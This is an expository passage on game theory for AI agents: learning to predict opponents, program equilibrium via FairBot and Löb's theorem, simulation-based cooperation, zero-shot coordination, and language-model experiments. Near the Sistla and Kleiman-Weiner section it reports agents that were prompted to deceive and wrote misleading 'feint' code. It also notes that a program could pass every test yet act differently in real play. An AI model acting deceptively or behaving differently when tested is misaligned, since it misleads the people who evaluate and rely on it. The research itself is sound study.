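- **Grain of truth:** Each agent considers a finite menu of opponent strategies, and the true one is on it with positive probability.
- **Identifiability:** Play eventually rules out every strategy on the menu that would call for a different response from the true one.
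- **A game that is not MM\*:** In an MM\* game, every player who commits to a single action, and whose opponent then best responds, can end up with less than the lowest payoff to which a hostile opponent could hold it. Matching pennies is an MM\* game, because a player who commits to heads or tails gets −1, while mixing guarantees 0. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not, since committing to defection yields 1, the same as the guarantee.

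The restriction on games comes from Thomas Norman's 2022 work. He showed that players can avoid Nachbar's conflict in many games if they only have to predict and respond well to what actually happens, but that the conflict remains in MM\* games.

The grain of truth assumption does not solve the original problem. Kang points out that a learning agent still follows one fixed strategy, because its prior and decision rule determine how it responds to every possible history. The opponent must therefore include this entire strategy among the strategies it considers possible, and the agent must do the same for the opponent's strategy. The theorem assumes that both sets of strategies meet this condition and gives no general way to construct them.

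### Kang's experiments

Kang tested the idea on three versions of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight model. The base version chose its action directly, with the model's reasoning turned off. The second version predicted the opponent's next move and then responded to it. The third, the sampling version, picked a likely opponent strategy from a list and chose its own strategy using simulated play.

The five games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, a coordination game called Battle of the Sexes, one about rival firms' promotions, one about a helper and a recipient, and one about a seller whose product quality is in doubt. Each version played each game 20 times, with at least 200 rounds each time, and Kang scored rounds 190 to 200.

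All three versions reached some equilibrium 100% of the time in every game, except that the base version did so 0% of the time in the product-quality game. Permanent defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma counts as reaching an equilibrium.

In a harder test, only rounds that followed a particular cooperative pattern counted. The prompt described the pattern and encouraged each agent to expect the other to follow it. When the agents knew the payoffs, the base and next-move versions scored 0% in every game. The table compares the sampling version's scores in that test with all three versions' scores when the agents had to learn their payoffs from noisy private observations.

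| Game | Sampling, known payoffs | Sampling, unknown payoffs | Next-move, unknown payoffs | Base, unknown payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 100% | 78.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 99.5% | 72.7% | 15% | 0% |
| Promotions | 100% | 75.9% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Helper and recipient | 99.5% | 79.1% | 4.5% | 5% |
| Product quality | 100% | 75% | 5% | 10% |

The difference is large and consistent, and it supports Kang's claim that predicting only the next move is not enough to sustain cooperation. But the prompt told the agents which strategy to expect, so Kang treats the result as a test of whether the model can carry out a cooperative strategy once it has favorable beliefs, not whether it can form those beliefs.

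In every match, both players were also copies of the same model using the same procedure. The experiments therefore did not test opponents with a different model, decision rule or menu, differences an agent should expect when it meets a stranger.

An agent may not notice that the opponent's strategy is missing from its menu. Suppose the wary player from the earlier example meets tit-for-tat, which is not on its menu. It defects in round 3 as before, tit-for-tat defects in round 4, and both continue to defect. The wary player's predictions are correct in every round, so it has no reason to doubt its menu. If it cooperated just once, tit-for-tat would cooperate in the next round, and the two could then earn 3 per round instead of 1.

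## Conditioning on the opponent's source code

If the wary player in the last example had read tit-for-tat's source code, it would have known its opponent's strategy before the first round. When each player's program can read the other's, choosing a different program can also change what the opponent does. Cooperation can then be an equilibrium even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once.

### Games between programs

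Tennenholtz's *Program equilibrium* (2004) starts from the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. In an open-source game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs an action, and the players get the payoffs that those actions earn in the original game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the open-source game.

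The players submit their programs simultaneously, although an agent may sometimes have reasons to commit earlier. The rules also have to cover programs that never finish running, for example by counting them as defecting.

A program may ignore the code it receives, so two programs that always defect still form an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but other equilibria now exist.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

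The simplest cooperative program follows two rules:

- If the opponent's program is identical to this one, cooperate.
- Otherwise, defect.

If both players submit this program, they both cooperate and earn 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the first player earns at most 1, so both submitting this program is a program equilibrium. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to work by Howard and McAfee in the 1980s.

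The equilibrium is fragile because the program compares text, not behavior. Two copies will defect against each other if one has an extra space or states the same rule in a different order, such as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate". Two developers who have never spoken are unlikely to write identical files, so the program relies on a prior agreement between them as well as readable code.

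Looser comparisons of text can be exploited. In Filan's interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word. He thinks the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

### Cooperating on proof

A sturdier program checks what the opponent does instead of how its code looks:

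- Search for a proof that the opponent's program cooperates with this one.
- If there is such a proof, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

Barasz and colleagues call this program FairBot. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can describe programs and proofs by encoding them as numbers. If the axioms prove only true statements about programs, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

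The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots play each other. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about the first. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that they cooperate.

Let □P stand for the statement that P has a proof in Peano arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, if Peano arithmetic proves "if □P, then P", it also proves P. The assumption is stronger than it looks, because Peano arithmetic cannot prove "if □P, then P" for every P.

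The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L is provable, then P."

1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable, since that is what L states.
2. If L is provable, Peano arithmetic can also prove that it is, by checking the proof. Together with step 1, this makes P provable.
3. By assumption, if P is provable, then P. So if L is provable, then P.
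4. The conclusion of step 3 is L itself. Peano arithmetic can carry out all of this reasoning, so L is provable.
5. By step 3 again, P follows.

Suppose two FairBots, whose code may differ, play each other. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The first cooperates if it finds a proof of B, so □B implies A. Similarly, □A implies B.
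2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part. So □(A and B) implies A and B.
3. Peano arithmetic can prove step 2 by examining the two programs. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves "A and B".

Both searches succeed, so both programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev. The pair of FairBots is also an equilibrium, because a player who replaces its FairBot with another program earns 3 if the new program cooperates and at most 1 if the new program defects.

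The result does not depend on spacing, variable names or programming language. The two programs can even use different axioms, if the axioms have enough in common.

### Limits on the length of proofs

A search through every possible proof might never end, so FairBot as described can't be run in practice. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) replaces it with a program that checks only proofs shorter than some length k. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs, which implies that two such programs still cooperate if k is large enough for each, even if their values of k differ.

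The limit on proof length can change what a program does even against a trivial opponent. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. With a limit of 10 characters, it cooperates with a program that always defects, because the proof that this opponent will defect is longer than that. It finds the proof and defects if the limit is a billion characters.

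Nobody yet knows how large k must be for two bounded FairBots to cooperate. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists finding an explicit bound as an open problem and asks whether the required k grows only polynomially with the length of the programs.

The outcome also depends on which statement the programs try to prove. Two copies of a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects will defect against each other, even though this rule seems more generous than FairBot's. As before, Löb's theorem guarantees that each copy can find the proof it looks for, but here that is a proof that the other defects.

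In the stag hunt, too, Löb's theorem determines the outcome only after the designers have decided which proof their programs will look for. If each program hunts stag when it can prove that the other will, and otherwise hunts hare, both hunt stag. Both hunt hare if each program instead looks for a proof that the other will hunt hare, hunts hare if it finds one, and otherwise hunts stag.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, earning 3 where it could have earned 5. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators. The additional proof needs the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Proving that FairBot defects against the always-defecting program means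 proving that FairBot's search for a proof of cooperation fails, but if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, everything would be provable and the search would succeed.

### Cooperating by simulation

Running the opponent's program and copying the result seems easier than proving anything about it. But if both programs do this, each waits for the other forever. A reflective oracle could break the loop, but so can a small amount of randomness. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed this program:

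- With a small probability e, cooperate.
- Otherwise, run the opponent's program on this program's code and do what it does.

When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. The chain stops at each level with probability e. The chance of reaching at least n simulations is (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. If e is 0.1, each needs nine simulations on average, and the chance of needing 50 or more is about 0.5%. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the earlier ones copy it, so both players always cooperate.

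Oesterheld compares this to tit-for-tat, with each deeper simulation corresponding to an earlier round of a repeated game, although the programs play only once.

To see when cooperation is a best response, suppose an opponent submits a program that cooperates with probability q. The simulation program then cooperates with probability r = e + (1 − e)q. The simulated run and the real one use separate random draws, so the opponent's expected payoff is

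3qr + 5(1 − q)r + (1 − q)(1 − r) = 1 + 4e + (3 − 5e)q − (1 − e)q²

The slope of this expression is 3 − 5e − 2(1 − e)q. It is smallest at q = 1, where it equals 1 − 3e. If e is at most 1/3, the payoff rises until q = 1, so always cooperating is a best response. If e is 0.4, an opponent that cooperates five times in six earns 3.02 on average, slightly more than the 3 it would earn by always cooperating.

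The upper limit on e depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting against a cooperator yields 4 instead of 5. In that game, e can be as high as 2/3.

A smaller e makes the program harder to exploit but lengthens the chain of simulations. With e at 0.1, a program that always defects earns 1.4 on average against the simulation program, which earns 0.9.

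### Which programs cooperate with each other

Two developers might both want cooperation and still choose different methods. The next table shows the average payoff to the program in each row when e = 0.1 and the search limit is high enough for FairBot to find its proofs.

| | Exact-copy program | FairBot | Simulation program | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy program | 3 | 1 | 1.4 | 5 | 1 |
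| FairBot | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Simulation program | 0.9 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |

Oesterheld's 2022 note proves that FairBot and the simulation program cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the simulation program cooperates. The simulation program either cooperates at random or copies FairBot, so it cooperates if FairBot does. A proof that the simulation program cooperates would therefore make it cooperate, which is the condition Löb's theorem requires.

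This is reassuring for developers who cannot agree on their code, but whether some pairs of programs cooperate depends on their exact settings. The note adapts PrudentBot to random opponents by requiring a proof that they have at least a probability θ of defecting against an unconditional defector. The simulation program with e at 0.1 does so exactly 90% of the time. If θ is 0.9, it and PrudentBot both cooperate. If θ is 0.91, PrudentBot defects, and the simulation program cooperates only 10% of the time. Raising θ by one percentage point therefore lowers PrudentBot's payoff from 3 to 1.4 and the simulation program's from 3 to 0.9.

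### How many equilibria programs can support

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for open-source games, meaning a theorem that describes all the payoffs that equilibria can support. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, state it as follows. Payoffs v₁, …, vₙ are achievable in a program equilibrium if and only if they meet two conditions:

- **Feasibility:** Some set of independently randomized strategies gives the players these payoffs.
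- **Individual rationality:** Each player i gets at least the lowest payoff to which the others could hold it, min over s₋ᵢ of max over aᵢ of uᵢ(s₋ᵢ, aᵢ).

The proof of the theorem uses variants of the exact-copy program. Each program plays its part of the desired outcome if the other player submitted the agreed program, and otherwise plays whatever hurts that player most.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can always secure 1 by defecting, so every feasible outcome that gives both players at least 1 is an equilibrium. Some of these are lopsided. For example, one player can cooperate 60% of the time while the other always cooperates, which gives them average payoffs of 3.8 and 1.8, respectively. The player who earns 1.8 accepts this because submitting any other program would leave it with at most 1.

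In the stag hunt, the theorem adds equilibria to a game that already had too many. A hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Both hunting hare is still an equilibrium, but now each hunter's probability of hunting stag can also be anything from 3/4 to 1. For example, the first hunter's program may hunt stag 75% of the time while the second's always does, which gives them 3.75 and 3. In the ordinary game, the first hunter would gain by always hunting stag. Here, the first hunter would need a different program to do that, and the second hunter's program would respond by hunting hare.

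An agent that knows the opponent's code and can work out what that code does no longer has to guess the opponent's behavior. But the designers still have to guess which programs the others will submit. The stag hunt gave no probability that the other hunter would choose stag, and the open-source version gives none for the programs the other designer might write.

### What simulation can sustain

The folk theorem relies on fragile comparisons of text, so Cooper and colleagues asked which of its equilibria can be supported by simulation. They prefer simulation because it treats programs that behave alike in the same way and can handle a large neural network about which nobody can prove anything useful.

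Oesterheld's original program does not extend easily to three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − e, every simulation starts 2 − 2e new ones on average. At e = 0.1 that is 1.8, so the number of simulations tends to grow without end.

Simulating only one other player, chosen at random, limits the number of simulations but can hide who is to blame. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which each of three players earns 6 if all cooperate. Players two and three can each defect, which raises the defector's payoff by 5 and lowers each other player's by 3. Player one cannot defect but can transfer 3 from either of them to the other.

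Suppose player two defects and earns 11. Player one's penalty alone would reduce that to 8, which is still more than the 6 player two would earn without defecting. If player three also defects in response, player two gets only 5. Deterring player two therefore takes both responses, and player one has to know who defected first. If player one simulates player two and sees a defection, player two may be responding to an earlier defection by player three.

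Cooper and colleagues' solution gives the programs a shared list of random numbers between 0 and 1:

1. Count the numbers on the list before the first one below e, and call this count T.
2. If T is 0, play an opening move.
3. Otherwise, run all the programs, including this one, on shortened versions of the list, so that they act as if they were at each earlier step.
4. Respond to the whole history of moves that this produces.

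Every simulation has a smaller T than the program that started it, so the process ends. Each program also has access to the order in which the others defected. With shared random numbers, these programs can support any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than the payoff the others could hold it to.

Without the shared list, a version of the program can still sustain cooperation in the three-player example, and it supports more two-player equilibria than Oesterheld's original. But Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based program can recover the whole folk theorem without the list. It is still unknown exactly which equilibria these programs cannot support. A shared source of random numbers is a more practical assumption than the previous section's shared oracle, but the players must also arrange it in some way.

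### When the outcome is hard to work out

Reading two programs is not always enough to tell how they will play against each other. Critch and colleagues left open what happens when a bounded FairBot meets its mirror image, with the same limit k on proof length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a specific proof system, FairBot defects and the mirror program cooperates for every k.

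The argument uses the symmetry between the labels "cooperate" and "defect". The proof system is Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols for the actions. Its axioms specify that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, but not which is which.

1. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
2. Swapping the actions in both programs therefore swaps both of their moves.
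3. Swapping the actions turns FairBot into the mirror program and the mirror program into FairBot, so the match has the same two players as before. The result is consistent only if they make opposite moves.
4. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. So FairBot must be the one that defects.

FairBot searches for a proof that the mirror program cooperates. The mirror program does cooperate, but only because its own search fails, and FairBot cannot prove within its limit that this search fails.

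The theorem doesn't use the payoffs, so it also applies to the stag hunt. For example, one hunter's program goes for the stag if it finds a proof that the other will, and otherwise hunts hare. The other's program hunts hare if it finds a proof that the first will, and otherwise goes for the stag. Neither program finds a proof, so the first hunts hare and earns 3, while the second goes for the stag alone and earns nothing. The hunters fail to coordinate even though each program has the other's code and makes no logical errors.

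Duclaux and colleagues also wrote the theory in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Language-model agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines in about two months. The work settled several more of Critch and colleagues' open problems and refuted one of their examples.

The outcomes of some contests remain unresolved even though both programs are short and guaranteed to halt. One program in the library cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent's code is identical to the mirror program's. It cooperates with FairBot because it finds no such proof. FairBot cooperates in return only if it can prove, within its own limit, that a search of the same length finds no such proof.

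Whether both programs cooperate depends on how long a proof must be to show that the system contains no contradiction below a given length, which is an unsolved problem in logic. If a short enough proof exists, they both cooperate; otherwise, FairBot defects.

An agent that has to act before it finds a proof could use probabilities instead. Levine suggests logical induction, a method that treats mathematical statements as stocks and sets their prices so that no efficient trader with limited risk can make unlimited profits. The price of "the opponent cooperates" is then used as its probability. The agent is again choosing a best response to a belief, but the belief now comes from studying the opponent's code.

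### Seeing only part of the program

Agents may also know something about each other without having the full code. One might know only which company built the other, or be able to test it on a few inputs. Duclaux and colleagues represent this with a transparency map, which takes the program a player submitted and returns the belief that the opponent's program receives about it. This belief assigns probability 1 to the true program under full transparency, and is the same for every submitted program when there is no transparency.

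FairBot is no longer safe in this setting. Its natural extension cooperates if the belief assigns a total probability of at least α to programs that FairBot would cooperate with. If α is 0.8 and this probability is 0.9, the extension cooperates, even though its opponent may be a program that FairBot would defect against.

The main theorem identifies when partial information makes no difference. A player has undetectable deviations if, whatever program it might submit and whatever belief that program might receive, it could substitute another program with two properties:

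- The opponent receives the same belief as before.
- The new program plays any action the player chooses.

If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game.

Suppose two programs are in equilibrium, but one player would earn more in the original game by changing its action. That player could submit a program that makes the change and looks the same to the opponent. The opponent's program would receive the same input and act as before, so the player would gain, which contradicts the assumption. Conversely, programs that ignore their input and always play their equilibrium actions can produce any pure Nash equilibrium.

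In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the theorem leaves mutual defection as the only possible outcome. In the stag hunt, it leaves both hunting stag together and hunting hare together, so the hunters still face their original choice. Testing a program on a few inputs does not help if the program can pass every test and still act differently in the real game. Information about a program helps only if it changes when the program's behavior does, regardless of how much information there is.

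The theorem gives a sufficient condition for transparency to have no effect and covers only equilibria in which players do not randomize over programs. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether greater transparency always enlarges the set of equilibrium outcomes.

### Programs with adjustable parameters

Proofs and exact comparisons suit short programs better than neural networks, whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, study a simple version in which each player chooses a single number θ. Player one cooperates with probability

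σ(θ₁ + γθ₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

and player two's rule is the same with the numbers swapped. (Here, e is the base of natural logarithms.) The coupling γ measures how strongly each player's behavior responds to the other's number. At γ = 0, neither responds at all.

Suppose both players start at θ = 0, where each cooperates half the time, and each then adjusts its θ to raise its own payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a small increase in a player's own chance of cooperating lowers its payoff by 1.5 times the increase, while a small increase in the other player's chance raises it by 3.5 times the increase. Raising θ₁ slightly raises player 2's chance of cooperating γ times as much as player 1's, so this raises player 1's payoff when 3.5γ exceeds 1.5. Selfish learning therefore starts moving toward cooperation when γ is above 3/7, or about 0.43.

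For payoffs R for mutual cooperation, T for defecting against a cooperator, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone, the general threshold is

γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S)

as long as the denominator is positive. The stag-hunt payoffs used here give 1/2. The threshold is above zero because hare is the better choice against an opponent who is equally likely to do either.

The threshold describes only the first steps of learning. To check that full cooperation is an equilibrium, Todorov and colleagues fix one player's number at its maximum and test whether the other player's payoff keeps rising as that player's own number increases to the same maximum.

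The rules of this model also fix the coupling, so the players do not decide how responsive to be. When Todorov and colleagues let neural networks learn their own sensitivity as well, networks that started above the threshold reached high payoffs, but those that started with no sensitivity did not reliably develop it. A system may therefore be able to represent conditional cooperation without learning to use it.

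### Language models that read and write strategies

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can predict a program's behavior from its code. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and removed the comments. A model had to say whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. In a second version, they hid the names of the strategies, and in a third, they scrambled every name in the code.

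The table shows accuracy for eight of the twelve models. The first two are reasoning models, and the others had instructions to reason step by step.

| Model | Original names | Strategy names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
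| GPT-4o mini | 80.1% | 78.4% | 72.2% |
| Mistral Small | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The stronger models did only slightly worse without the names, so they were mostly following the logic of the code. Step-by-step reasoning was important, because without it Mistral Small scored 40.2% on the original programs, which is worse than chance. Programs that use randomness were harder for the models to classify.

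These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher. But the task was easier than an open-source game. The opponent always cooperated, so a model did not have to work out how two programs would respond to each other's code.

In a second experiment, agents based on Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. The programs played ten rounds of a game, and then each agent could read the other's code and write a new program. Each match repeated this cycle ten times, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner repeated each pairing ten times. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used here, and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can collect their own coins or take the other player's, which costs that player 2 points.

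Each agent had one of three instructions: maximize its payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone, simply maximize its payoff, or use deception where it helps. GPT-4o classified the programs the agents wrote.

- **Cooperative agents** mostly wrote defenses against the opponent's previous program and sometimes copied parts of it. They rarely tried to exploit it.
- **Selfish agents** mixed defenses with attempts at exploitation.
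- **Deceptive agents** tried exploitation most often and were the only ones to make much use of feints, meaning code intended mainly to mislead. One wrote a Coin Game program that tried out each possible move, simulated a greedy reply and chose the move with the best result.

All three types generally earned the most when paired with cooperative agents. Selfish and deceptive agents took only moderate advantage of them.

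The programs read their opponents' code most in the first round of writing and much less afterward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved toward short programs similar to tit-for-tat, which respond to the opponent's moves without needing its code. Playing ten rounds probably contributed more to cooperation there than anything like FairBot did. The agents may also have known these strategies from their training data, and since they all used the same underlying model, the experiment did not test separately built opponents.

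Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types of agent become more common. In the Coin Game, selfish agents always took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and of deceptive agents were both stable, and the starting mix determined which emerged.

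## Choosing when several outcomes are stable

Players who can read each other's code have more equilibria to choose from than players who can't, and they still have to settle on the same one. Coordination is their only difficulty if they value the outcomes equally, but if each prefers a different outcome, each also has a reason to hold out for its favorite.

### Matching without labels

In the earlier game where two players earn 1 by both choosing left or both choosing right, players whose rule ignores the names "left" and "right" can only toss a coin. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) extends this to n options. Players who ignore the names and cannot tell themselves apart must choose each option with probability 1/n.

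When two players each earn 1 for choosing the same one of n options, a player who chooses evenly at random is guaranteed an average of 1/n, because the chance of matching the other player's choice is always 1/n. No strategy guarantees more, because a partner who randomizes evenly matches every choice equally often. With ten options, the guarantee is 0.1. If the players instead earn 1 for choosing different options, the same strategy guarantees (n − 1)/n, or 0.9 with ten options.

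When two people each call heads or tails and win only if they agree, they usually succeed by both choosing heads. The economist Thomas Schelling used this example in 1960 to explain focal points, outcomes that players converge on because they stand out to all of them. In another of his examples, two friends who have lost each other in New York must each decide where to go. The payoffs don't favor any meeting place, so the friends have to rely on what they both know about the city.

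Later researchers distinguished several ways to find a focal point. A player can choose whatever comes to mind first, choose what it expects the other player to think of first, or look for a principle that singles out one option. All of these assume that both players see the same labels and find the same ones prominent.

### Coordinating on the odd one out

Agents from different developers may not share any labels. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) studied how such agents could coordinate when they first meet, if their developers agreed on a training method but never trained the agents together.

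Suppose two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the other is worth 0.9. In self-play, the usual training method, an agent practices with a copy of itself, and the pair settles on one of the nine better levers. Two agents trained separately this way choose the same lever with probability 1/9, so they average about 0.11 points. If both pull the 0.9 lever, they score 0.9.

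Other-Play finds the odd lever by changing the practice partner. In each training game, it renames the partner's actions and observations at random, using only renamings that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged. The agent looks for the joint policy π that maximizes

E over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where J is the team's expected payoff, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the policy, and φ is a random renaming. Always pulling a particular one of the nine levers scores 1/9, because the renaming usually moves the partner to another lever. Pulling the odd lever scores 0.9, because no permitted renaming can move it. Other-Play would still choose this lever if it paid only 0.12.

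Hu and colleagues argued that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too, and that no other pair of methods in equilibrium gives a higher expected score. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, their agents did better with separately trained partners than self-play agents did. They also did better in preliminary tests with human partners.

### Ties between equally good policies

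The argument assumes that Other-Play has only one best policy. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows that Other-Play can have several incompatible best policies. In the paper's example, two players choose between two levers in each of two rounds. They gain 1 point for a match and lose 1 for a mismatch, and they see each other's first choice before the second round.

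Without labels, the players can only choose at random in the first round. If they happen to match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. These policies are equally good under Other-Play, but a player who repeats won't match one who switches. The table shows the expected total payoff to each player.

| | Partner repeats after a match | Partner switches after a match |
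|---|---|---|
| Repeats after a match | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Switches after a match | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The designers have agreed on a training method, but they must still coordinate on which of its solutions to use. Treutlein and colleagues solve this with a shared tie-breaking rule, under which each designer trains several policies, scores them with the same randomly generated function, and keeps the highest-scoring one. They prove that this method is optimal when designers can share an algorithm but not labels, and that using it is an equilibrium.

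The paper describes relying on an arbitrary scoring function as unsatisfactory, because designers who can agree on one have already made the kind of prior arrangement that the method was supposed to replace. A natural preference for simple policies might favor repeating over switching, but the designers would then have to share that preference. The paper proposes a stricter test in which designers may share general ideas but not code, parameters or random seeds, though it says the line between a general idea and a detail is vague.

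Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested how much the details of the code matter. They wrote 22 versions of Other-Play for a cooperative game called Yokai, varying the type of neural network and other training choices, and trained each eight times. After discarding the 11 versions whose agents played poorly even with their training partners, they paired agents from separate training runs. Pairs averaged 4.89 when both agents came from the same version and 4.85 when they came from different versions.

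This is encouraging for designers who have agreed to use Other-Play, though it comes from one team, one game and one underlying learning algorithm. It doesn't rule out the problem of ties, because if separate runs of the same code break ties differently, scores within a version would fall too and the comparison would show no gap.

### What language models converge on

Language models do share labels, because they learn from much of the same text. Ballestero and colleagues compared 16 models available in November 2025 with 301 people in the United States. The subjects answered 12 open-ended questions, such as naming a city, a color or a positive number, under one of three treatments:

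- **Picking:** any valid answer would do.
- **Coordination:** the subject won only by giving the same answer as another subject.
- **Divergence:** the subject won only by giving a different answer.

Each model answered every question 50 times under each treatment, with no memory of its earlier answers. In the last two treatments, the prompt stated that the other player was also a language model. The table shows how often two randomly chosen answers matched.

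| | Picking | Coordination | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 3.5% |
| Two copies of the same model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The models were much better than people at matching each other's answers and much worse at giving different ones. They matched more often because their answers were already similar before any reward was offered. Rewarding matches raised agreement by 14 percentage points for copies of the same model, 16 for different models and 17 for people.

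The models looked for focal points when they had to match. They gave the number 1 in 78.8% of those answers, compared with 5.8% when any number would do. Their written reasoning also mentioned which answers would be prominent or obscure, depending on which the task called for.

The models failed to differ even though they could produce alternatives. When Ballestero and colleagues had each model list 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, agreement between copies fell to 12%, and agreement between different models fell to 4%. Copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time when rewarded for differing.

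Information about the partner made little difference on average. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy raised agreement by 1.7 points in the coordination treatment and lowered it by 2 points in the divergence treatment. Telling it that it faced a person changed agreement by about 1 point in each. None of these average effects was statistically significant. In the divergence treatment, however, models not built for step-by-step reasoning differed significantly more often when told they faced a copy.

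Separately built models may therefore coordinate quite well on shared labels, even when they know little about each other. But in these games, both players gained equally from every successful outcome.

### When each side prefers a different outcome

The drivers at the one-lane bridge have conflicting interests. If one goes and the other waits, the one who goes gets 7 and the one who waits gets 2. They get 6 each if both wait, and 0 each if both go and crash. The game has two equilibria in which neither driver randomizes, one for each driver going first. Drivers who can't tell their roles apart are left with the mixed equilibrium, in which each waits two thirds of the time, gets 4.67 on average and has a one in nine chance of a crash.

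Reading each other's programs may not be enough for advanced AI systems to avoid crashes. In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni examines three ways two bargainers, Alice and Bob, might try to make their demands compatible, and argues that none is guaranteed to work.

Bob could inspect Alice's program before choosing his own. But if her program can detect this, Alice has a reason to make it more demanding when he looks, because someone who looks first is probably willing to adapt to what he finds.

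At the bridge, suppose Bob thinks there is an 80% chance that Alice's program will wait if he does not look. The table gives his expected payoffs.

| Bob's choice | If her program ignores whether he looked | If her program always goes when he looks |
|---|---|---|
| Look, then choose his best response | 6 | 2 |
| Commit to going without looking | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Commit to waiting without looking | 5.2 | 5.2 |

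Bob does better to look if looking has no effect on Alice's program. But if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that her program penalizes looking, he does better to commit to going. If Alice reasons the same way about him, both go and crash, although each expected a payoff of 5.6.

The argument depends on Alice being able to react when Bob inspects her program. DiGiovanni notes that the program itself may not need to react, since Alice could watch for the inspection and then lock in an aggressive program. Bob loses nothing by looking if he can do it in secret, or if Alice has already fixed a program that cannot detect inspection.

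Bob could instead submit a program that waits if Alice's program would go and otherwise goes. If Alice submits the same kind of program, both programs will wait and each player will earn 6. But Alice can earn 7 by submitting a program that always goes, since Bob's will then back down. If Bob expects this, he may prefer a program that never backs down.

**Relying on similar reasoning.** If Alice and Bob think alike, each might treat its own choice as determining the other's. DiGiovanni replies that agents can be capable without thinking similarly enough for this to work.

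DiGiovanni concludes that Nash equilibrium is a poor default prediction for such bargaining. Equilibrium requires each agent to have accurate beliefs about the other's strategy, and these agents can have a reason to avoid the information that would make their beliefs accurate. DiGiovanni does not conclude that conflict is inevitable, or even that risking it is rational.

One objection is that rational agents should learn to predict each other from past behavior, as in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. DiGiovanni answers that past behavior may be a poor guide to a new and more important negotiation. Bob's earlier choices depended on what he then believed about other agents, and he has revised those beliefs since. Alice could also extrapolate from his record in several reasonable ways.

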